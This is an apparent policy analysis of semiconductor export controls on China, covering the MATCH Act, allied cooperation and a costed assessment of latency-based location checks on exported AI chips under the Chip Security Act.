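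The main gap now is the servicing of machines that China already owns. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and Tokyo Electron, a large Japanese toolmaker, are still allowed to service equipment in Chinese factories, even models they can no longer sell there. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials are barred from doing so. Suppose a company has 100 working machines and stops buying new ones. With servicing, it keeps all 100. If a lack of parts and engineers puts 15 percent of the working machines out of use each year, it has about 61 after three years. A ban on servicing can therefore reduce China's capacity, while a ban on sales can only limit its growth. But Chinese engineers would learn to do more of the repairs, and ASML would have to break its service contracts.

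Washington's strongest means of pressure is its claim to jurisdiction over foreign goods. Under the "de minimis" rule, a foreign-made product falls under American export law if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value. The Foreign Direct Product Rule, which dates from 1959, also covers some foreign products made with American technology or software, even if they contain no American parts. In October 2023 BIS reduced the de minimis share to zero for certain advanced lithography machines. In December 2024 it extended the Foreign Direct Product Rule to more equipment, but exempted Japan, the Netherlands and about 30 other countries. The exemption gave those governments a reason to keep their own controls.

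A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands agreed to limit its exports only "under significant duress", with "hammers in the background". Allied governments object that such rules infringe their sovereignty, as they did in the pipeline dispute. The rules also give foreign toolmakers a commercial reason to design American parts out of their products, as some European satellite makers did. None of America's partners has a similar rule, so none can follow its own goods from country to country in the same way.

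### Congress tries to force a match

In April 2026, members of both parties introduced a bill to make allies' technology controls as strict as American ones. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, starts from the view that the United States and its allies have an advantage in the technology behind advanced computing. Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Propose Crackdown on Chip Tool Sales to China* (2026) lists ASML and Tokyo Electron among the companies the bill targets. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on April 22, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

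As introduced, the MATCH Act would ban exports of DUV lithography systems to all of China and name five Chinese chip companies as restricted by law. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before Washington expanded the Foreign Direct Product Rule. The bill would also restrict servicing of installed machines. Its Senate sponsors complain that current rules put American companies last because allied toolmakers face weaker restrictions (Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*).

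The sponsors have a good case under the binding condition. If Tokyo Electron can sell a tool that Applied Materials can't, Applied Materials loses the order and the American control denies China little. But the deadline is a weakness because it would give Chinese factories about five months to buy machines and spare parts. A secret negotiation followed by a joint announcement would give them less warning, but a legislature has to pass its laws in public.

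The threat would probably influence the Dutch, since ASML makes light sources for its machines in San Diego. But the bill would make a private threat public. A Dutch minister who gives in privately can present the result as Dutch policy, which is harder under a deadline set by Congress.

### Singapore and Malaysia

For AI chips, the most important partners include countries that host data centres but make no advanced chips, such as Singapore and Malaysia. Neither is an American treaty ally, and both trade heavily with China. Both benefit from being places where American and Chinese companies can do business.

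Singapore's ministers say the country has no legal duty to enforce another state's unilateral export controls, but won't tolerate deception by companies on its territory. In February 2025, prosecutors there charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about where servers would end up, a charge that did not depend on American export law. This approach helps against smugglers who lie, but not against a company that openly sells something Singapore allows.

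Malaysia's export permits for American AI chips go further, but they cover only chips that leave the country, not those that Chinese companies rent inside it. Renting brings Malaysia investment and jobs, so the country is helping to stop the kind of leakage that earns it little. To restrict renting, Washington has relied on its own licence terms for suppliers in the region.

An assessor should count foreign data-centre hosts as outside suppliers of computing power, even if all their chips are imported. In the long run, they could also change whose chips they buy. If American licences become too slow or uncertain, a Malaysian operator could fill a new data centre with Huawei's chips once Huawei has enough to export. The United States would then have no control over who rented them.

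### Threat, payment and compulsion

A simple example shows why even willing allies may keep selling. Suppose two countries can supply the target. Each earns $2 billion a year from it, and either could earn $4 billion if the other withdrew. Each values a weaker target at $3 billion a year, but the target is weaker only if both stop selling.

If its partner sells, a country gets $2 billion from selling and nothing from stopping. If its partner stops, it gets $4 billion from selling and $3 billion from stopping. So each country sells, regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if neither sold. A payment or penalty of just over $1 billion is enough to keep a country out of the market if it trusts its partner to stay out too. If it expects its partner to sell, the payment or penalty must be over $2 billion. Toshiba Machine reasoned similarly when it heard about the French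 sales.

Countries gain more from stopping sales to a target when they share a threat from it. If each country valued a weaker target at over $4 billion, trust alone would be enough to get them to stop. The best recent evidence is the response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when the United States, the European Union and their partners quickly restricted many of the same goods. The shared threat from China is weaker. South Korean companies have cut their exports of advanced chips to comply with American rules, but the South Korean government has passed no such controls of its own. Even when countries share a threat, some companies may break the rules, as French and Japanese exporters broke CoCom's at the height of the Cold War.

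Compensation has worked, though mostly on a small scale. In the 1980s Washington offered neutral countries easier access to American technology if they adopted controls like CoCom's, and several did, including Switzerland and Finland. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 offered chipmakers subsidies if they agreed not to greatly expand their production in China, and TSMC and Samsung accepted billions of dollars. Washington also gave TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix waivers to supply their own factories in China with restricted technology. Waivers cost American taxpayers nothing and keep partners in the coalition, but they let more technology into China.

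Pressuring allies has had mixed results. It failed in the pipeline dispute, when European governments openly defied Washington. In the Toshiba case, Japan denied everything for about a year and began to investigate only after Congress took an interest. This suggests that the threat of sanctions helped, although a government paper released by the CIA credits cooperation with Japan and Norway for the reforms and argues against making sanctions mandatory. Pressure also seems to have influenced the Dutch.

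Washington's ability to compel an ally depends on how badly the ally needs what Washington can withhold. Almost no chip factory can do without American tools or design software, so the threat to withhold them is strong for now. But each use of the threat gives foreign companies another reason to find substitutes. If a toolmaker needs six years to replace its American parts, a threat that works in 2026 may fail in 2032. Compulsion therefore suits a government that wants to delay an adversary by a few years better than one that wants to deny it the technology permanently.

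## A full assessment of location checks on exported AI chips

Before adopting a safeguard, a government has to weigh the adversary's likely responses, the costs, the side effects and allies' reactions together. Several published schemes help by rating controls on a few scales. These schemes are useful checklists, but each leaves out something that matters for a measure such as a location check, which confirms that an exported AI chip is where its buyer said it would be.

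### Existing scoring schemes

*The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues, 2023) assesses whether a control is feasible and desirable. A control is feasible if it has a reasonable chance of preventing misuse without serious practical problems, and desirable if it is likely to reduce security risks without unnecessary harm to military, economic, political and technical interests. The University of Maryland researchers examine seven features of a technology, such as whether it is hardware or software and how widely it has spread, and place it on a chart with four quadrants.

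Of the five technologies Gallagher and colleagues placed on the chart, only hypersonics came out as both feasible and desirable to control, and only if the goal was to keep more countries from acquiring the technology. They thought denial would do little to hold back China and Russia, which already had advanced programmes. An assessor therefore has to choose the goal before using the chart. Gallagher and colleagues call their placements subjective and offer them as a starting point for debate. But because the chart rates whole technologies, it can't show whether a particular device's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

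In *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, Goswami, an analyst at the Takshashila Institution in Bengaluru, uses two grids. One plots the imposing countries' control of the supply chain against how well they cooperate, and the other plots the target's research ability against its access to other partners. Goswami suggests that a coalition should attempt complete denial only if it controls some minimum share of world production (70 percent, as an illustration). If the target has strong research, Goswami suggests limiting controls on emerging technologies to five to seven years and regularly reviewing the target's patents, research spending and foreign partnerships.

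This scheme accounts for adaptation, but it lacks a counterfactual. Goswami treats India's eventual mastery of nuclear technology as a defeat for the countries that refused to help it after 1974, yet also says that outside help could have spared India huge costs and delays. If those countries wanted to delay India, they succeeded for decades. The production threshold can also mislead, because a coalition with 96 percent of the market denies the target nothing if producers outside it can meet the target's whole demand.

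*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or restricting AI chips by technical readiness, on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It also distinguishes between commercial cheats, well-funded groups and states, and argues that devices should be designed to reveal tampering rather than to make it impossible. But a safeguard can be technically ready and still have little effect on an adversary. For example, software that recognises AI training has reached 95 percent accuracy, and Ansari rates it deployable where data centres cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work.

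*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) avoids this confusion by stating that its scores show how strongly a policy emphasises aims such as national security, not whether it works.

### Why a total score misleads

Suppose an assessor scores a location check out of 10 on five criteria. It gets 9 each for cost, readiness, coverage and detection, but 0 for response, because nobody acts when chips go missing. Its average of 7.2 is higher than that of a measure that scores 6 on everything, even though only the second measure would stop any smuggling.

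When each step depends on the one before, the assessor should multiply the steps' success rates. If 90 percent of chips carry the check, officials notice 90 percent of diversions among those chips, and they act on 10 percent of the diversions they notice, then they act on about 8 percent of all diversions. Covering every chip would raise that only to 9 percent, while acting on twice as many of the noticed diversions would raise it to 16 percent. The assessor should then subtract costs and side effects from whatever benefit remains.

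### How a chip can prove where it is

A location check relies on a secret cryptographic key inside each chip. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns the signature, and the server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. The signature shows which chip answered, and the reply time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

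Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so each millisecond of delay allows a distance of about 100 km. The strict physical limit is about 150 km per millisecond of delay, because no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum (300 km per millisecond).

Suppose a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur tests a chip that should be in Malaysia. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is almost 1,900 km away. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away if the signal travels at fibre speed, and at most 1,500 km away if it travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, so it can't be in China. If the reply takes 15 milliseconds, those limits rise to 1,500 km and 2,250 km, so the test rules out Hainan only if we assume fibre speed. A server in Hanoi, which is much closer to the Chinese border, would have to receive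 the reply within about a millisecond to rule out China.

Extra delay can hide a chip's position but can't make the chip look nearer. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow reply, or none, is ambiguous because the chip may be in Shanghai or in Malaysia behind a slow network. The time the chip takes to sign the number also makes it look farther away, so officials need landmark servers close to the data centres they want to check.

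Satellite positioning would be more precise, but according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, the signals are too easy to fake and often can't get through a data centre's walls. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from IAPS, where Grunewald works, concludes that the delay method is precise enough to help enforce export controls. Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have already built a basic version for Nvidia's H100.

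The method has several known weaknesses. If officials assume that signals travel over ordinary fibre but a cheat has a faster link, a chip can be farther away than they think. Using the strict limit removes this problem but makes the check less precise. An adversary who controls a landmark server can falsify its measurements. Someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key, after which a signed reply no longer proves that the chip is there. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying chips by hardware characteristics instead of a key. This method identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

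The check also can't work until a data centre switches the chip on and connects it, so it can't locate chips in a lorry or a warehouse. Requiring every exported chip to send its first reply within 60 days would limit this gap, because officials would at least learn by then which ones had never arrived.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia introduced its own location software in December 2025, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) reported that it had no "kill switch". The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available for free in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). Customers install a small program on their servers. It sends data about the chips to an Nvidia cloud service, and customers use the results as evidence in audits, as World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控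 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains.

The software was optional until November 30, 2026, when Nvidia said it would require it for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that Fleet Intelligence then covered more than 100,000 chips. That is probably around 1 percent of the world total, which Epoch AI's figures imply is about 20 million H100-equivalents. The customers who volunteered are also the least likely to be smugglers.

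The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached forbidden users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026.

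In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to include the bill in the final version of the annual defence bill, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century. The Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

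In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an opponent of the bill whose members include Nvidia, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has an interest in saying so, and Nvidia put nothing in writing. However, Nvidia has since made its own tracking software compulsory for some customers, so it is hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

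Others fear that a tracking requirement would introduce a backdoor. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the text it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a set area). This limits what the bill demands, but doesn't by itself forbid anyone to build such a mechanism.

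Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues against expecting much from chip controls in general. Even well-enforced controls won't stop China, it argues, because developers increasingly improve their models through better algorithms and design. Location checks could still be worthwhile as a cheap way to enforce the controls if they delay China's progress long enough.

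### Goal and likely responses

Newsroom America reports that the bill as drafted would allow facility inspections, company attestations or signal-based checks. An attestation is only a company's word, so it matters a great deal which method Commerce chooses. Suppose Commerce chooses the strictest option and requires every newly exported chip to respond to a landmark server once a week. If a customer's chips stop responding without a good explanation, suppliers stop shipping to that customer and officials inspect the site.

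A reasonable goal for the location-check law is to delay Chinese AI developers by reducing the number of chips they get from smugglers. It can't permanently deny them chips, because they can also use Huawei's chips and rented ones. Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds and the November 2026 rule on rented compute would apply even without the law, so the assessor should credit the law only with what it adds to them.

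A smuggler's simplest response is to let the chips stop responding to location checks. The new owner can keep them from connecting to the landmark servers, and chips without a kill switch will work as well in Shanghai as in Malaysia. The smuggler can do this without defeating any cryptography, but needs a front company it is willing to lose once officials notice that the chips have stopped responding.

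Buyers could also look for older chips that lack the check, rent chips that are actually in Malaysia, or order more from Huawei. A state could attack the keys or the landmark servers, but it has little reason to while front companies are cheap.

### Cost of defeat

Losing a front company, like developing a bypass, costs little per chip if many chips share the cost. Suppose a convincing front costs $2 million to set up and receives 2,000 chips a month. If an inspector exposes it after a year, it has passed on 24,000 chips at a setup cost of about $83 each. If suppliers cut it off after two months, it has passed on 4,000 at $500 each.

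An extra $500 won't deter anyone from smuggling a $30,000 chip that sells for at least 50% more in China. The check makes smuggling harder because moving 24,000 chips now takes six front companies instead of one. Each needs a plausible data centre, and a supplier has to agree to sell scarce chips to six unfamiliar customers in a year. The check is therefore much more effective if suppliers look closely at new buyers.

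Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the defender would pay under $1 million for firmware (the software built into the chip) and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. IAPS had estimated less than $1 million to set up and maintain a scheme for several years, so the newer figures are more cautious. They add up to at most $13.5 million in the first year, or $13.50 per chip if chipmakers export a million covered chips.

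### Leakage closed and time bought

The check covers some routes to China much better than others:

| Route | What the location check reveals |
|---|---|
| A front company moves installed chips to China | Missing replies within weeks |
| Chips disappear on the way to the buyer | Nothing until the deadline for the first reply |
| Smugglers buy chips exported before the requirement | Nothing, unless the owners install an update |
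| A Chinese company rents chips abroad | Nothing, because the chips are where they should be |
| A Chinese company uses Huawei's chips | Nothing |

A recent case shows where a location check could help. Bloomberg reported finding Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a newer generation than the H200, in a Shanghai data centre. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that the server maker Gigabyte confirmed shipping the machines to a customer in Malaysia. With a working check, the supplier would have known, without relying on press reports, that the chips had stopped responding from Malaysia or had never started.

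ChinaTalk's central estimate of the compute available to China is 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Keeping out 100,000 H100-equivalents would reduce the total by 3.6 percent. If compute needs halve every eight months, as before, this would delay Chinese developers by about 13 days on average. A developer that relied heavily on smuggled chips would lose more time. If Chinese companies replaced half of the lost compute by renting, the average delay would fall to about a week.

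### Detection and response

Weekly replies would reveal missing chips much sooner than occasional visits, but chips that haven't been smuggled also stop replying. Suppose repairs and network faults keep 1 percent of a million chips offline at any time. Officials would then see 10,000 silent chips without any smuggling, and a front company that diverted 2,000 would raise the total only to about 12,000. The diversion would be obvious if officials looked at each customer separately, because a company with 4,000 chips would normally have about 40 silent, and this one would have more than 2,000. Small diversions could still pass as ordinary failures.

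Officials would have to allow a week or two for network failures before treating a site that stops replying as suspicious. They would then need to check the site by video or in person, because a missing reply doesn't show where the chips went. Non-working replicas like those in the Super Micro indictment couldn't sign a reply, so inspectors would be harder to deceive.

Enforcement is the weakest part of the current arrangements. Nvidia has not disclosed any enforcement procedures or penalties for customers who fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a report that cloud companies must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners, so losing that status is one possible penalty. A supplier can withdraw it or refuse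 new orders far faster than prosecutors can win a case abroad.

Nvidia loses little by refusing orders during a shortage, but it will lose sales once supply catches up, so the law should require the halt rather than leave the decision to Nvidia.

### Side effects

Foreign buyers may reasonably worry that an update could let location-reporting software disable their chips. China's complaint about the H20 showed how a government can use that worry against American chips. Buyers may also object to giving the United States a continuous record of where their computers are. Any new software can also contain flaws that attackers could exploit.

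Lost sales could cost far more than the check itself. If American companies lost 1 percent of their sales of a million $30,000 chips to other suppliers, they would forgo $300 million in revenue, or $150 million in profit at a 50 percent margin. That is more than ten times the highest published cost of running the scheme for a year. The loss would be zero if other customers bought the chips, as they probably would in a shortage. The assessor should therefore re-estimate the loss whenever the backlog of orders shrinks.

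### Administration and allies

The check would require Commerce to write the rule, chipmakers to put keys and software in place, and someone to keep a registry of where each chip belongs. Avellar and Grunewald think the check could be ready in about a year. If a law passed in December 2026 and Commerce took another six months to write the rule, the first required replies would arrive in mid-2028. Until then, smugglers could buy chips without the check.

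Following up alarms would take more staff than running the servers. If 10,000 foreign customers used covered chips and 2 percent of those customers triggered an alarm each month, officials would have 2,400 cases a year, more than twice as many as BIS's officers abroad could visit. They would have to settle most cases by video or through private auditors. Much of the remaining work would fall on sales companies. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) expects Nvidia's partners in Malaysia and Singapore to be particularly affected.

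The government could instead spend the money on more officers abroad. At an assumed $500,000 a year per officer, $13.5 million would pay for 27 more, enough for about 2,500 extra visits. But without location data, they would have to choose sites from paperwork, and they would see each site for only a few hours a year. The best use of the money is probably a smaller network of servers in the riskiest countries and some extra officers to visit sites where chips stop responding.

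Location checks require less of allies than most chip controls do. Malaysia's trade minister has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its chips, to prevent unauthorised re-exports, so Malaysia and Washington want some of the same information. The checks also don't restrict Malaysia's rental business, which makes them easier for Malaysia to accept but leaves the rental route open. Officials would still need permission to inspect silent sites, and Chatham House warns that Washington's frequent policy changes have made it hard for partners to plan.

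### A low and a high estimate

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers took 480,000 H100-equivalents to China in 2025. The number of chips a location check would keep out in a similar year depends mainly on three shares: the share of smuggled chips that carry the check, the share of these that belong to buyers whom officials notice diverting chips, and the share of those buyers' orders that are stopped in time.

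Suppose a front company orders 12 equal monthly shipments. If suppliers stop after two, the halt keeps back 83 percent of the chips. If they stop after 11, it keeps back only 8 percent. The table rounds these to 80 and 10 percent, and the other values are also assumptions:

| Assumption | Low | High | Chips kept out if only this rises from low to high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips that carry the check | 50% | 90% | 26,000 |
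| Diversions that officials notice | 60% | 90% | 22,000 |
| Orders that a halt stops in time | 10% | 80% | 115,000 |

The check keeps out about 14,000 chips a year, or 3 percent of the smuggled total, if all three are at their low values, and about 311,000, or 65 percent, if all three are high. The speed of the halt accounts for most of the difference. A scheme with nearly complete coverage and excellent detection would keep out only about 39,000 chips if suppliers took 11 months to act. The estimate of total smuggling is also very uncertain, but changing it would raise or lower both results in the same proportion.

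Location checks would delay Chinese developers by about two days under the low estimate and six weeks under the high one, not counting any lost compute they replace. At the highest published operating cost, each chip kept out costs the defender about $940 in the low case and $43 in the high case. Adding the possible $150 million in lost profit raises these figures to about $11,000 and $530. The checks are good value if the halt is fast, even with some lost sales, but hard to justify if the halt is slow and sales are lost, unless the government mainly wants the information.

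The check is therefore worth adopting if the rule makes suppliers stop shipping within about two months after chips stop responding without explanation. Even then, it delays adversaries by only weeks, so the government shouldn't count on it to preserve a lead of years. It would also need limits on rented compute, because otherwise many of the buyers it cuts off would rent the same chips abroad.

### Indicators and a review date

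Before the requirement starts, the government should publish what it will measure and which results would change its mind. Otherwise officials can pick whichever figures look best afterwards. These thresholds are examples:

| Indicator | Supports keeping the check | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Covered chips that replied in the past month | Over 95% | Under 80% |
| Test disconnections that officials notice within a month | Over 90% | Under 60% |
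| Typical time from unexplained silence to a halt in shipments | Under 60 days | Over 180 days |
| Smuggling into China | Quantity falls while the black-market premium rises | Quantity rises |
| Compute that Chinese companies rent abroad | Grows no faster than before | Extra growth exceeds the smuggled compute lost |
| Foreign buyers who leave over the check | Under 0.5% | Over 2% |

In the test disconnections, a cooperating data centre would disconnect some chips without telling the people who watch the replies, and an auditor would time how long they took to notice. The detection time and the reply rate are measures of performance. The figures for smuggling and rented compute are closer to the strategic goal but harder to obtain, so officials should start collecting black-market prices and rental data before they announce the rule.

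If the requirement began on July 1, 2028, the law could set a review for January 1, 2030. Eighteen months would give officials time to see several front companies stop responding and record how quickly suppliers reacted. Goswami's limit of five to seven years would be too long for this measure, because smugglers can respond within months and chips lose much of their value in a few years. An office that doesn't run the scheme, such as Congress's audit agency, should do the review.

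The law should also specify whether the requirement lapses or continues if Congress does nothing by the review date. Letting it lapse would require its supporters to show that it worked, while letting it continue could leave exporters paying for a system whose alerts nobody investigates.
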